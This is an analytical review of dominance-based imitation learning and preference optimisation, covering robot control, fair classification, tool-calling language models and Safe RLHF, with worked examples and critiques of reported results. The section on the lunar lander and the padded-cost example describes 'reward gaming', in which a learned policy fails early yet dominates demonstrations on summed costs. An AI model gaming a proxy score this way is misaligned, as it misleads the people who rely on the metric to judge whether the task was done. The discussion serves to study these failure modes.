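The comparison method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that a movement's probability falls exponentially as its cost rises, and it finds the cost weights that make the recorded movements most likely. Each method produced the lowest-cost movement under its own weights. The movements from subdominance minimisation dominated 78% of the unseen demonstrations, compared with 50% for maximum entropy.

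The learned weights help explain the gap. People wobble sideways as they move towards a target, so an almost straight movement beats all their demonstrations on the three sideways features. Subdominance minimisation therefore needed only tiny weights on those features and concentrated on the trade-off between distance and velocity along the line. Maximum entropy fitted its weights to how much people wobble and put a large weight on acceleration, even though a movement that beats a demonstration on velocity usually beats it on acceleration too.

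Subdominance minimisation was also less sensitive to the choice of training data. Ziebart and colleagues learned new weights from each test task alone and compared the resulting movement with the one produced by weights learned from all 200 training tasks. The movement from single-task weights had a higher cost, by an average of 1.03% for subdominance minimisation and 3.68% for maximum entropy.

### What happens when the slow movements are removed

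One remedy for uneven demonstrations is to discard the bad ones, so Ziebart and colleagues removed a growing share of the slowest movements from the training data. Maximum entropy improved, most sharply when the very slowest movements were removed, and reached 72% at best. Subdominance minimisation slowly got worse, and maximum entropy was ahead once at least 70% of the training demonstrations had been removed.

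The order reversed because the test data still contained the slow movements. Ziebart and colleagues explain that heavy cleaning removes support vectors that are typical of the test data. The formula for squared velocity suggests that removing the slow movements also removed the standard for low velocity. Slow movements do badly on distance but well on velocity, so a learner that sees only fast movements has little reason to keep its velocity low enough to dominate the slow ones.

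When they also removed the slow movements from the test data, subdominance minimisation stayed ahead at every level of cleaning. The reversal therefore happened because the training and test demonstrations no longer came from the same source, which the finite-sample bounds also assume. It also shows the risk of cleaning by a single measure such as speed, since a demonstration that is poor on one feature may set the standard on another.

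The experiment benefits from using real human demonstrations. But the same 20 people produced the training and test data, so it provides little evidence about how the methods would work for new people. The test also scored both methods by dominance, although only one was trained for it. Nobody asked the participants whether they would have preferred the learned movements.

### Fairness measures as features

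Memarrast and colleagues applied the idea to decisions about people, such as predicting who will reoffend. A demonstration here is a whole batch of yes-or-no decisions instead of a trajectory. The features are four costs of the batch:

- prediction error, the share of decisions that turn out wrong;
- the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a "yes";
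- the equalised odds gap, the larger of the differences in the groups' true positive and false positive rates;
- the predictive rate parity gap, the larger of the differences between groups in how often the outcome occurs among people who got the same decision.

Reducing all three gaps to zero at once is generally impossible, so most methods for fair classification require someone to choose a trade-off. Training for dominance over existing decisions makes that choice unnecessary.

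The experiments used two standard datasets. Adult has 45,222 records, and the task is to predict whether income exceeds $50,000, with groups defined by gender. COMPAS has 6,172 records, and the task is to predict reoffending, with groups defined by race. Memarrast and colleagues generated 50 synthetic demonstrations for training. For each one, an existing fairness algorithm trained on a random part of the data and then made decisions about the rest. In some experiments, they added noise by randomly flipping a share of the outcomes and group labels in that algorithm's training data. The learned classifier dominated between 96% and 100% of the demonstrations, depending on the dataset and the noise.

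These percentiles are much higher than in the cursor experiment, but the demonstrations were probably easier to beat. The algorithm behind the Adult demonstrations was designed for low error and a small demographic parity gap, and the one behind the COMPAS demonstrations for low error and a small equalised odds gap. Neither was designed to do well on all four measures, whereas the learned classifier was trained to. The learner also computes its measures from the true outcomes, while the noisy decision-makers learned from corrupted ones, which may partly explain why the percentile rose with the noise. The results show that subdominance can train a classifier to improve on several conflicting measures at once, but not that the classifier would outperform human judges or loan officers.

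### Five simulated control tasks

Shah and colleagues went back to sequential behaviour. Their policies learn by trial and error in a simulator and receive negative subdominance in place of a reward. The policy keeps a pole upright on a moving cart in cartpole, lands a spacecraft in lunar lander, and moves a simulated robot forward in hopper, half-cheetah and walker.

For each task, they recorded 100 demonstrations from a mediocre policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The demonstrations varied widely in quality, with returns from −196 to 284 in the lunar lander task. The return is the total of the task's built-in reward, which is not given to the imitator.

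They trained five versions of their method. One learned offline, from the recordings alone, and another also practised in the simulator. Two compared snippets of behaviour. The last learned its own three features from labels that sorted the demonstrations into acceptable and unacceptable. The rivals were:

- behavioural cloning;
- T-REX, which learns a cost function from ranked demonstrations and then optimises it, in its original version and in a version restricted to weighted sums of the same cost features;
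- GAIL and AIRL, in which a second network tries to tell the imitator's behaviour from the demonstrator's and the imitator learns to fool it.

The main measure, the acceptability ratio, is a policy's rate of dominance divided by that of a random demonstration. Across the five tasks, the subdominance methods had a ratio above 1 in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 5 of 25 for the rival methods. The gap was smaller for true returns, where the subdominance methods had a higher average than the demonstrations in 22 of 25 cases, compared with 13 of 25 for the rival methods.

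A policy with a ratio above 1 can still dominate few demonstrations. Behavioural cloning had a ratio of 8.73 on walker. Because it cannot have dominated more than 100% of the demonstrations, a random walker demonstration dominates at most 1/8.73, or about 11%, of the others. The best subdominance ratio on walker, 2.15, therefore corresponds to at most 25% of demonstrations. The same calculation gives at most 25% on hopper and 48% on half-cheetah. So the policies had no guarantee of being acceptable for most hopper and walker demonstrations.

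### Where acceptability and return part

The table shows the policy with the highest acceptability ratio on each task, and the policy with the highest true return.

| Task | Demonstrations' average return | Highest ratio | That policy's return | Highest return | That policy's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 116 | 2.68 (fixed snippets) | 199 | 200 (three methods) | 2.04 to 2.62 |
| Lunar lander | 113 | 2.24 (learned features) | −269 | 268 (three methods) | 0.49 to 1.16 |
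| Hopper | 858 | 6.40 (GAIL) | 601 | 2,657 (T-REX on cost features) | 0.00 |
| Half-cheetah | 686 | 3.99 (GAIL) | 1,595 | 1,626 (offline subdominance) | 1.93 |
| Walker | 891 | 8.73 (behavioural cloning) | 526 | 2,592 (learned features) | 1.86 |

On three of the five tasks, the policy with the highest ratio earned less reward than the demonstrations did on average. On those three tasks and half-cheetah, that policy came from either a rival method or the version that learned its own features.

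A low ratio with a high return is the easier mismatch to explain, because a policy can do better under one particular weighting without dominating. T-REX kept the cartpole upright almost perfectly, but its ratio was only 0.04 because it moved the cart sideways much more than the demonstrations did. Someone who cares only whether the pole falls would be happy with T-REX, but the ratio also accounts for anyone who could object to the sideways movement.

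The opposite mismatch is more worrying. The lunar lander policy with learned features dominated demonstrations more than twice as often as a random demonstration did, even on the original hand-written features, but its average return was −269, lower than the worst demonstration's −196. If the return never fell when a cost feature fell, every run that dominated a demonstration would have a return at least as high as that demonstration's. So the return almost certainly depends on something other than the totals of the cost features, and the policy did badly on it.

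### How a failure can dominate a success

The lander's six features are the squares of its horizontal position, vertical position, horizontal velocity, vertical velocity, angle and angular velocity. None of them records whether it landed or crashed. Shah and colleagues chose features that would not leak the true reward, which makes the test of imitation more realistic but also makes a mismatch likely.

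A second problem is that the features are sums of non-negative costs over the run, so a run that ends early has fewer steps to pay for. Their appendix gives an example in which every step costs 10 except reaching the goal, which costs nothing:

| Run | Ordinary steps | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, reaches the goal | 4 | 40 |
| Slower imitator, reaches the goal | 6 | 60 |
| Imitator that fails early | 3 | 30 |

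The failed run dominates the demonstration, but the slower successful run does not. Shah and colleagues compare this to "reward gaming", in which a learner scores well without doing the task.

Early endings may also explain the hopper and walker results. Both robots earn reward for as long as they keep moving, and an episode can end when they fall, so a robot that falls early has a low return and low costs. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report how long the runs lasted, but the half-cheetah results offer some support. Half-cheetah episodes always run to full length in the standard simulator, and GAIL had both a high ratio and a high return on that task.

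If short runs have low total costs, bad demonstrations may be harmful too. One hopper demonstration had a return of just 6, presumably because the robot fell almost at once. When costs are summed over a run, this demonstration is one of the hardest to dominate, and subdominance minimisation concentrates on the hardest ones.

The remedy in the appendix is padding, which adds a fixed penalty for each step missing from a short run, up to a chosen length. Suppose the length is seven steps, counting the final one, and the penalty for each missing step is 10. The failed run's total penalty is then 70, and each successful run's is 60. Padding makes failure the worst outcome in this example, but the demonstration no longer beats the slower imitator. A designer would have to choose the padding penalty carefully, which brings back some of the judgement about trade-offs that dominance was supposed to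 avoid. Shah and colleagues used padding for misaligned features when training started from a random policy. In the main experiments, their online policies started from a policy trained offline.

### What the authors reply

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that GAIL's high ratios do not translate into high returns, citing hopper as an example. They highlight walker and cartpole as tasks where learned features helped, but do not comment on the return of −269.

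They answer in general that it is a strong assumption that all demonstrations share one fixed true return, because under satisficing theory each demonstrator can have different standards. They expect dominance to improve the true return only when the cost features can at least approximate that return.

The first part of this answer would be persuasive if the demonstrators were human. It is less so here because the demonstrator was a policy trained on the true return, so there was a single standard, and the experimenters knew it. The second part is right, but it limits what anyone can infer from a high ratio. In an application the true return is not available, and a company choosing by the ratio alone would have picked the policy that scored 2.24, which was the worst of the five subdominance policies at landing a spacecraft.

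This suggests that the choice of features can matter more than the choice between methods, but it doesn't refute the proofs, which cover only the listed features. Online subdominance minimisation without learned features had a ratio above 1 and a return above the demonstrations' average on all five tasks, which is probably the best result in the paper.

That version also performed well when data quality varied. Shah and colleagues removed the best or worst 10% to 40% of demonstrations, ranked by true return. As the remaining demonstrations got worse, the method generally kept a higher return than T-REX and AIRL. Half-cheetah was an exception, because T-REX did unusually well there. On cartpole, both T-REX and subdominance minimisation still beat even the best demonstrations.

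### Human lunar lander pilots

In another test, non-expert players landed the spacecraft with a video game controller. The returns of their 100 demonstrations ranged from −419 to 303, more widely than those of the synthetic demonstrations. The table shows each method's average return over three training runs.

| Source of behaviour | Average return |
|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 173 |
| Online subdominance | 193 |
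| Online subdominance with fixed snippets | 6 |
| Offline subdominance | −25 |
| Behavioural cloning | −75 |
| Online subdominance with optimised snippets | −76 |
| AIRL | −197 |
| GAIL | −254 |
| T-REX on cost features | −310 |
| Online subdominance with learned features | −487 |
| T-REX | −569 |

Only one of the ten methods beat the human average. Its lead of 20 points is small compared with the human returns' standard deviation of 118. A few terrible landings also pull the human average down, so a typical human landing may have scored higher than 193. The policy was much more consistent, with a standard deviation of 5. But the lander started with the same push over the same terrain every time, so the result does not show that the policy could land with a different push or on different terrain.

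The learned features failed again, producing a policy whose average return was below that of the worst human landing. There is no acceptability ratio for the human data, so it is unclear whether this policy would have looked good by that measure too.

### Comparing a language model's own responses

More recent work trains language models using Pareto comparisons among a model's own responses. This is reinforcement learning rather than imitation, because the rewards are known and no expert is involved. These experiments can show whether Pareto comparisons are a useful training signal, but not whether the trained policy dominates anyone's demonstrations.

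*GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains two small models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, to call software tools. One reward is for calling the correct tools with the correct arguments. A second is for longer reasoning, and rises with the number of words up to 512. Some experiments add a third for following the required format.

The model writes four responses to each prompt. An earlier method, GD²PO, discards any response that is above the group's average on one reward and below it on another, because the two signals conflict. Xu and colleagues found that this wastes information. With two rewards, 23% of the discarded responses contained exactly the correct tool calls, and 88% either strictly dominated another response to the same prompt or were strictly dominated by one. GPDPO recovers these pairs. If response $y_w$ strictly dominates $y_l$, it adds the loss

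$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[u(y_w)-u(y_l)]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ is a positive constant and $u(y)$ is the average change in the log-probability of the response's tokens since the model generated it. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the dominated response to the dominating one. It is only a supplement, with a weight of 0.1, to a main objective that still adds up the rewards with equal weights.

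This method depends on allowing ties. In one GD²PO training run with the smaller model and two rewards, 52,421 pairs that included a discarded response showed strict dominance, which allows a tie on one reward. Only 6,374 showed strong dominance, which allows no ties (Xu and colleagues call this strict dominance). Of the 46,047 pairs with a tie, 29,229 were tied on correctness and differed only in reasoning length. More than half of the usable pairs therefore trained the model to reason at greater length but gave it no direct signal about which tools to call.

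On API-Bank, a test with 597 questions about tool use, GPDPO had the highest accuracy in all four comparisons.

| Model and rewards | GPDPO | Best rival | Extra questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, two rewards | 64.99% | 62.48% | 15 |
| 4 billion, two rewards | 66.00% | 65.49% | 3 |
| 1.7 billion, three rewards | 63.32% | 62.48% | 5 |
| 4 billion, three rewards | 65.33% | 64.15% | 7 |

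Each figure comes from one evaluation of one training run. With 597 questions, an accuracy near 65% has a standard error of about two percentage points. The consistency across the four comparisons is more convincing than any single gap.

The variants of the method are more informative about dominance. Using only the strongly dominating pairs lowered the smaller model's accuracy with two rewards from 64.99% to 63.48%. Ordering the pairs by total reward lowered it to 61.81%, below GD²PO's 62.48%. Total reward ranks almost every pair, including those where each response is better on a different reward, so extra comparisons seem to have helped only when they did not require trading one reward against another. This evidence, too, comes from one training run per variant.

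### Many pass-or-fail checks

The GPDPO experiments used only two or three rewards, so they leave open whether Pareto comparisons still work when there are many. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with up to 60 features, each a check that a program either passes or fails.

Suppose three programs have the results (1,1,0), (0,0,1) and (1,0,0) on three checks. The first dominates the third, and the second is not comparable with either. The method gives each program a score $s_i$, which rises with its probability under the current policy relative to a reference policy. It then imagines ranking the programs from the top down, choosing each next program with probability proportional to $e^{s_i}$. Three of the six possible rankings put the first program above the third, and their total probability is

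$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_3}}.$$

Training increases this total. The second program's score drops out, so the learner never has to decide where that program belongs.

In their controlled test, the policy writes a version of FizzBuzz, a programming exercise that usually requires a program to output "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 5, "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and the number itself otherwise. The policy fills in three branches, each with a divisor from 2 to 60 and one of the three words. Each input from 1 to 60 is a separate check. Only two of the $(59\times 3)^3$, or about 5.5 million, ways to fill the branches are correct. An initial policy that chooses uniformly would have less than a one-in-five chance of writing a correct program in 512,000 attempts.

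This is why a reward for passing every check never brought the probability of writing a correct program to 90% in 512,000 attempts. Rewarding the share of checks passed reached that level in three of five training runs for the divisors 3 and 5, three for 3 and 7, and one for 3 and 11. Pareto comparisons reached it in every run, after about 100,000 attempts or fewer on average. Yamashita and colleagues also trained with the same ranking objective but ordered the programs by the share of checks passed. This needed more attempts than Pareto comparisons for the first two pairs of divisors and failed in two of the five runs for the third, so the advantage of Pareto comparisons does not come from the ranking objective alone.

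The runs for 3 and 11 show that a policy can score well on average and still almost always fail on one input. The only input up to 60 divisible by both numbers is 33. After 153,600 attempts, the policies rewarded for the share of checks they passed were passing 98.07% of checks on average, but had only a 0.03% chance of getting 33 right. Policies trained on Pareto comparisons got 33 right 99.28% of the time.

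## Experiments that train for stochastic dominance

### Matching trajectories with demonstrations

Subdominance training compares each of the imitator's trajectories with every demonstration. Farajzadeh and colleagues (2025) instead use optimal transport to match the imitator's trajectories with the demonstrations, and define the training objective over the matched pairs.

Matching can make a difference. For example, the expert courier's trips score (3,0) or (0,3). Suppose each pair's penalty is the imitator's total shortfall on the features where it scores lower than the demonstration.

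| Learned courier | Average penalty over all pairs | Average penalty over the best matching |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy, (3,0) or (0,3) | 1.5 | 0 |
| Always (2,2) | 1 | 1 |

Averaging over all pairs favours the compromise courier, because half of the copy's pairs combine a rough trip with a smooth one. Matching favours the copy, which makes matching a natural choice for what Farajzadeh and colleagues call pluralistic imitation, which should support demonstrations that differ in kind.

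If a single matching has no penalty, Strassen's theorem gives multivariate stochastic dominance. Farajzadeh and colleagues say they aim for dominance under each of a range of reward functions, which requires only a suitable matching for each function.

Training will rarely bring the penalty to exactly zero, but a small penalty still limits the damage. Let $(\hat X,\hat Y)$ be the matched feature vectors of the imitator and the expert, and let $Q_I$ and $Q_E$ be their reward quantiles under a weighting $w$ that sums to one. Then

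$$\int_0^1\big[Q_E(p)-Q_I(p)\big]_+dp\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot(\hat Y-\hat X))_+\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k(\hat Y_k-\hat X_k)_+\Big].$$

The first step holds because, for a single reward, pairing the outcomes in sorted order gives the smallest average shortfall of any matching. The second step holds because no weight exceeds one. The right-hand side is the matched penalty, so the penalty limits the average shortfall across quantiles under every weighting, but not the loss at a particular threshold. For example, the (2,2) courier has a penalty of only 1, but a customer who needs a punctuality score of 3 never gets it.

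### Improving a policy for several people at once

The 2026 paper by Farajzadeh and colleagues applies stochastic dominance to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a policy on people's rankings of its outputs. Such methods usually assume that everyone has the same underlying reward and that their rankings differ only because of noise. The new method, stochastically dominant preference optimization (SDPO), allows each person to have a different reward. It compares the trained policy with the policy before training, $\pi_0$, instead of with an expert.

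A policy $\pi$ dominates $\pi_0$ for a person if

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r(y)]$$

for every reward function $r$ that agrees with the person's ranking of the outputs. This is first-order dominance with the person's ranking in place of a numerical reward. Equivalently, for every $k$, the new policy must be at least as likely as the old one to produce one of the person's top $k$ outputs. Nobody has to estimate how much better one output is than another.

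Farajzadeh and colleagues show that moving probability from output $y$ to output $y'$ preserves dominance for everyone if every person ranks $y'$ at least as high as $y$. This condition means that $y'$ Pareto dominates $y$ when each person's ranking counts as a feature. Suppose two people rank four routes, and the initial policy takes each route 25% of the time.

| Route | First person's rank | Second person's rank |
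|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 4 |

The method goes through the people in random order and moves probability to each person's favourite from outputs that everyone ranks below it. If the first person goes first, D's probability moves to A and C's then moves to B, so A and B end up with 50% each. If the second person goes first, the probability of both C and D moves to B, which ends up with 75%, while A keeps its 25%. Either way, nobody has to accept a compromise between A and B. The learner then trains the policy towards the resulting distribution.

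The rule guarantees more than the definition requires. It moves probability only to outputs that are at least as good for everybody, so a single matching works for all the people. This matters for the paper's claim of improvement under any social welfare function, which combines people's rewards into one measure of welfare. In the earlier shoe example, treat the numbers of left and right shoes as two people's rewards. Replacing the expert with the imitator improves each person's distribution, so it satisfies the definition, but it lowers welfare as measured by the worse-off person's reward in each outcome. The shifting rule would not make this change, because moving from (1,1) to (3,0) or (0,3) hurts one person. The rule therefore also misses changes that would improve each person's distribution separately.

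"Improvement" here includes no change. If two people have exactly opposite rankings, the rule permits no shift. This outcome is more likely in large groups. If ten people ranked the outputs independently, they would all agree on the order of a given pair only one time in 512.

### Two rankers and a simulated robot

Farajzadeh and colleagues tested SDPO on the simulated robot Point Bot. Two rankers judge the robot's routes, and only one of them objects to the grey regions. They trained the initial policy by behavioural cloning on demonstrations that reflected both rankers' preferences.

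The experiments compared SDPO with two other ways of improving the clone. The reward-model method trained on a weighted combination of both rankers' true rewards, with a bonus for varied behaviour. Self-play preference optimisation used the rankers' judgements between pairs of the policy's own trajectories.

| Measure | Reward model | Self-play | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in ranker 1's average reward | +0.843 | +1.800 | +0.620 |
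| Change in ranker 2's average reward | −0.404 | −0.223 | +0.438 |
| Change in an equal mixture of the rewards | +0.549 | +1.772 | +1.090 |
| Favourable pairs, ranker 1 | 79.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Favourable pairs, ranker 2 | 36.4% | 41.0% | 98.8% |
| Win rate, ranker 1 | 78.7% | 96.6% | 69.2% |
| Win rate, ranker 2 | 36.2% | 40.8% | 72.1% |

The changes are measured in standard deviations of the initial policy's reward. To count favourable pairs, Farajzadeh and colleagues took 100 trajectories from the new policy and 100 from the initial one, and found how many they could pair one-to-one so that the ranker preferred the new trajectory in each pair. The win rate is how often the ranker prefers a new trajectory to an initial one.

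An exact copy of the initial policy provides a useful baseline. Its win rate would be 50%. With $n$ trajectories from each policy and no ties, the average number that cannot be paired favourably is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\binom{2n}{n+k}\Big/\binom{2n}{n}=\frac12\left(\frac{4^n}{\binom{2n}{n}}-1\right),$$

because the $k$-th term is the probability that the copy falls behind by at least $k$ somewhere in the sorted lists. For $n=100$ this is about 8.4, so a copy would average nearly 92% favourable pairs. SDPO's 98.8% for ranker 2 is therefore better than copying, though by less than it might seem, while 41.0% and 36.4% are far worse.

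SDPO's win rates are much lower than its shares of favourable pairs, as we would expect of a policy that improves on varied behaviour and stays varied. For each ranker, the reward-model policy scores almost the same on both measures. That happens when a policy does nearly the same thing every time, because each of its trajectories then beats about the same share of the initial ones, however we pair them. Farajzadeh and colleagues found that this policy had collapsed to one of the two kinds of route. Self-play produced both, but rarely avoided the grey regions. SDPO produced both and a range of routes in between.

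### The price of protecting everyone

Self-play raised the equal mixture of the two rewards by 1.772 standard deviations, compared with 1.090 for SDPO. Someone who adds up the rankers' rewards should therefore prefer self-play, although it lowered ranker 2's reward below its level before training.

Each row of the table is scaled by its own standard deviation, so gains and losses in different rows can't be compared directly. But if the mixture is a plain average of the two rewards, we can work out the relative sizes of the standard deviations from any two of the methods, and the third then fits to within rounding. Ranker 1's standard deviation is about 2.2 times the mixture's, and ranker 2's is about 1.9 times. In units of the mixture's standard deviation, switching from SDPO to self-play raises ranker 1's reward by about 2.6 and lowers ranker 2's by about 1.2. The guarantee therefore ruled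 out a trade in which the winner gained about twice what the loser lost. This gives up a lot if the two rankers are equally important and the winner can compensate the loser. The guarantee is easier to justify if they are strangers and ranker 2 depends on the existing service.

The experiment is small, with one simulated task and two rankers whose rankings came from known reward functions. Real people's rankings would contain errors, and a mistaken ranking can block a shift that everyone would like or permit one that somebody would not. The starting policy was fairly easy to improve, since all three methods made its routes more goal-directed. The rule can move little probability once a policy has few outputs that everyone dislikes.

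### Dominance as a way to infer the reward

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use first-order dominance in the opposite direction. They look for a reward under which the expert dominates the learner. Their reward is itself random, so the same action in the same state can pay differently each time. The loss for a candidate reward is

$$\int_0^1\big[Q_I(p)-Q_E(p)\big]_+dp,$$

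which averages the learner's lead over the expert across quantiles, counting only the quantiles where the learner is ahead. One step of training changes the reward to reduce this lead. Another changes the policy to do better under the current reward.

If the current reward is minus the delay, the courier who saves three minutes on every trip has a loss of 3. SDPO or subdominance training would favor this lead, but Wu and colleagues' reward step treats it as a sign that the reward is wrong and looks for one under which the expert does at least as well. A low loss therefore doesn't show that the learner is better than the expert. It also doesn't identify the reward, since a constant reward always fits. Wu and colleagues do not claim to recover a unique true reward.

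The policy step also uses an approximation, because increasing the loss directly is impractical. The policy instead maximises one risk measure, by default the average over the worst 5% of returns. First-order dominance would require the policy to do at least as well on every measure in a large family that includes this one.

Comparing distributions adds information about risk. In a small grid world, a risk-averse agent could walk to a goal with a reliable reward or to one whose reward varied. It chose the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. From these demonstrations, the method inferred that both goals were rewarding and that one goal's reward varied. A Bayesian method that matched only average returns recovered neither the variance nor an accurate map of the average reward.

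In three simulated robot tasks, risky postures or speeds had a 10% chance of a large penalty at each step, and the experts were trained to avoid risk. The table gives the average returns of policies learned from ten demonstrations.

| Task | Expert | Wu and colleagues' method | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 3,540 | 3,469 | 2,828 |
| Hopper | 892 | 886 | 346 |
| Walker | 1,478 | 1,526 | 1,321 |

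The learner roughly matched the expert on all three tasks. Its small lead on walker is well within the variation between runs. In another half-cheetah test, Wu and colleagues matched averages instead of using the dominance loss and kept the rest of the method. Performance fell from 1.00 to 0.22, on a scale where the worst of six variants scored 0. So comparing whole distributions can help a learner imitate a risk-averse expert, even though it does not certify improvement.

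*Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) aims to match the expert rather than for dominance in either direction. The paper proves that, for any finite list of candidate rewards, a policy from a restricted class can reproduce the expert's joint distribution of accumulated rewards at every stage. If the candidates are the reward features, this policy is equivalent to the expert under multivariate stochastic dominance, so no user is worse or better off with it than with the expert.

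### Sorting a language model's rewards

With a single reward, optimal transport finds the best matching by sorting both lists of rewards and pairing them in order, from lowest to highest. Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues used this method in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (2024) to train language models on responses labelled "chosen" or "rejected".

Their reward for a response is the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under a reference model. Let $u_{(i)}$ be the $i$-th lowest reward among $n$ chosen responses and $v_{(i)}$ the $i$-th lowest among $n$ rejected ones. The training loss is

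$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[u_{(i)}-v_{(i)}]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ a positive constant. It falls as the chosen responses' rewards rise above the rejected ones' at each position.

Direct preference optimisation, a standard method, has a similar loss but compares two responses to the same prompt. The sorted loss also works on data with only one response per prompt, but it can miss a failure on an individual prompt. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses have rewards of 1 and 2 on one prompt, and 3 and 0 on another. The sorted rewards are 1 and 3 for the chosen responses and 0 and 2 for the rejected ones, so the chosen responses dominate, even though the rejected response to the first prompt has the higher reward.

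Melnyk and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model and tested it on AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with reference answers. Training raised the model's score from 17.1% to 31.3%, compared with 27.4% for direct preference optimisation. The sampling error on such a score is roughly 1.6 percentage points. On six other benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge and reasoning, the two methods scored within about half a point of each other. The models are old now, but the result is reasonable evidence that sorted comparisons are a practical training signal.

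The training loss compares the trained model's rewards for two sets of existing responses, so dominance means that the model has learned to tell the sets apart. A variant for paired data requires the trained model to separate chosen from rejected responses more widely than the reference model does. Neither version compares the quality of the responses that the two models write, so dominance in training is not evidence that the trained model dominates the reference model.

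### A constraint on harm

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, do compare what two models write. They build on Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximises average helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm. An average can hide rare but severe harms, so they replace the limit with a condition on the whole distribution of harm scores. In its unweighted form, the condition is (in costs)

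$$\int_0^1\big[Q_{\text{ref}}(p)-Q_{\text{new}}(p)\big]_+dp\ \ge\ \kappa,$$

where $Q_{\text{ref}}$ and $Q_{\text{new}}$ are the quantiles of the harm score before and after this training, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement, set to 10 in the experiments.

Although the aim is first-order dominance, this condition does not enforce it. The integral includes only the quantiles where the new model is less harmful, so greater harm at other quantiles does not affect it. For example, suppose all of the old model's responses have a harm score of 0, while 99% of the new model's responses score −11 and 1% score 1,000. The integral is 0.99 × 11 = 10.89, so the new model satisfies the condition.

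The new model's average score in this example is −0.89, so Safe RLHF with a limit of −10 would have rejected it. In general, the reduction in average harm is

$$\int_0^1\big[Q_{\text{ref}}(p)-Q_{\text{new}}(p)\big]_+dp\ -\int_0^1\big[Q_{\text{new}}(p)-Q_{\text{ref}}(p)\big]_+dp .$$

If this difference is at least $\kappa$, so is the first integral, but the first integral can reach $\kappa$ when the difference does not. The unweighted condition is therefore looser than the limit on average harm that it replaces. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires the second integral to be zero, and say that it typically approaches zero near the end of training. A constraint that directly limited the second integral would be closer to their aim.

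Their other versions weight the gap at each quantile, usually more heavily towards the most harmful responses. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model three times for each version. The table shows the share of responses that the harm model classified as safe. It also compares the responses with Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, where GPT-4o-mini judged which response was less harmful.

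| Training | Safe responses | HarmBench wins, ties and losses against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55% | 11.5%, 20.4%, 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| Unweighted | 92% | 38.0%, 22.2%, 39.8% |
| Weight near one quantile | 88% | 39.6%, 28.6%, 31.8% |
| Linearly rising weight | 94% | 34.2%, 37.0%, 28.9% |
| Exponentially rising weight | 96% | 28.0%, 52.2%, 19.9% |
| Weight only on the worst responses | 97% | 28.6%, 46.5%, 24.9% |

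The unweighted version did no better than Safe RLHF on either test, as expected for a looser constraint. The improvements came from versions that put more weight on the worst responses, so they seem to reflect the emphasis on severe harm more than dominance. The version that put weight only on the worst responses had a higher average harm score than Safe RLHF and was less helpful, while the exponential version was about as helpful as Safe RLHF. The differences on HarmBench are small compared with the variation between training runs, but they support the safe-response figures, which came from the same harm model that guided the training.

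### What a single reward leaves out

A model can improve on a single harm score while getting worse on one kind of harm. Suppose the score is the sum of privacy harm and toxicity harm. The old model's responses have harms of (2,0) or (0,2) with equal probability, and the new model's always have harms of (1.5,0). The new model's total is always 1.5 instead of 2, so it dominates on the total. But its average privacy harm is 1.5, up from 1, so it doesn't even Pareto-dominate the old model on average harms.

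Melnyk and colleagues merged features in this way when each response in their data had scores for several attributes, such as safety, faithfulness and helpfulness. They added up the scores and labelled responses with totals above the median as chosen and those below it as rejected. An unsafe response could therefore count as chosen if it was helpful enough. Training for dominance of the chosen responses would then teach the model to trade safety for helpfulness in the same way.

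Chittepu and colleagues treat helpfulness and harm separately, but they constrain only the distribution of harm, not how the two occur together. A model could in principle be helpful mainly when it is harmful, and safe mainly when it refuses to answer. Their results suggest this did not happen. For the version with exponentially rising weights, 98% of the responses that scored higher on helpfulness than the untrained model's were safe, compared with 66% of those that scored lower.

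Sorting cannot rank vectors such as (3,0) and (0,3). A learner could repeat the sorted comparison for many weightings with little compute. This would catch the privacy example at the weighting that counts only privacy, but leave the weightings between those tested unchecked. SDPO avoids this problem by moving probability only when all its rankers agree, but it gives up every improvement on which they disagree.
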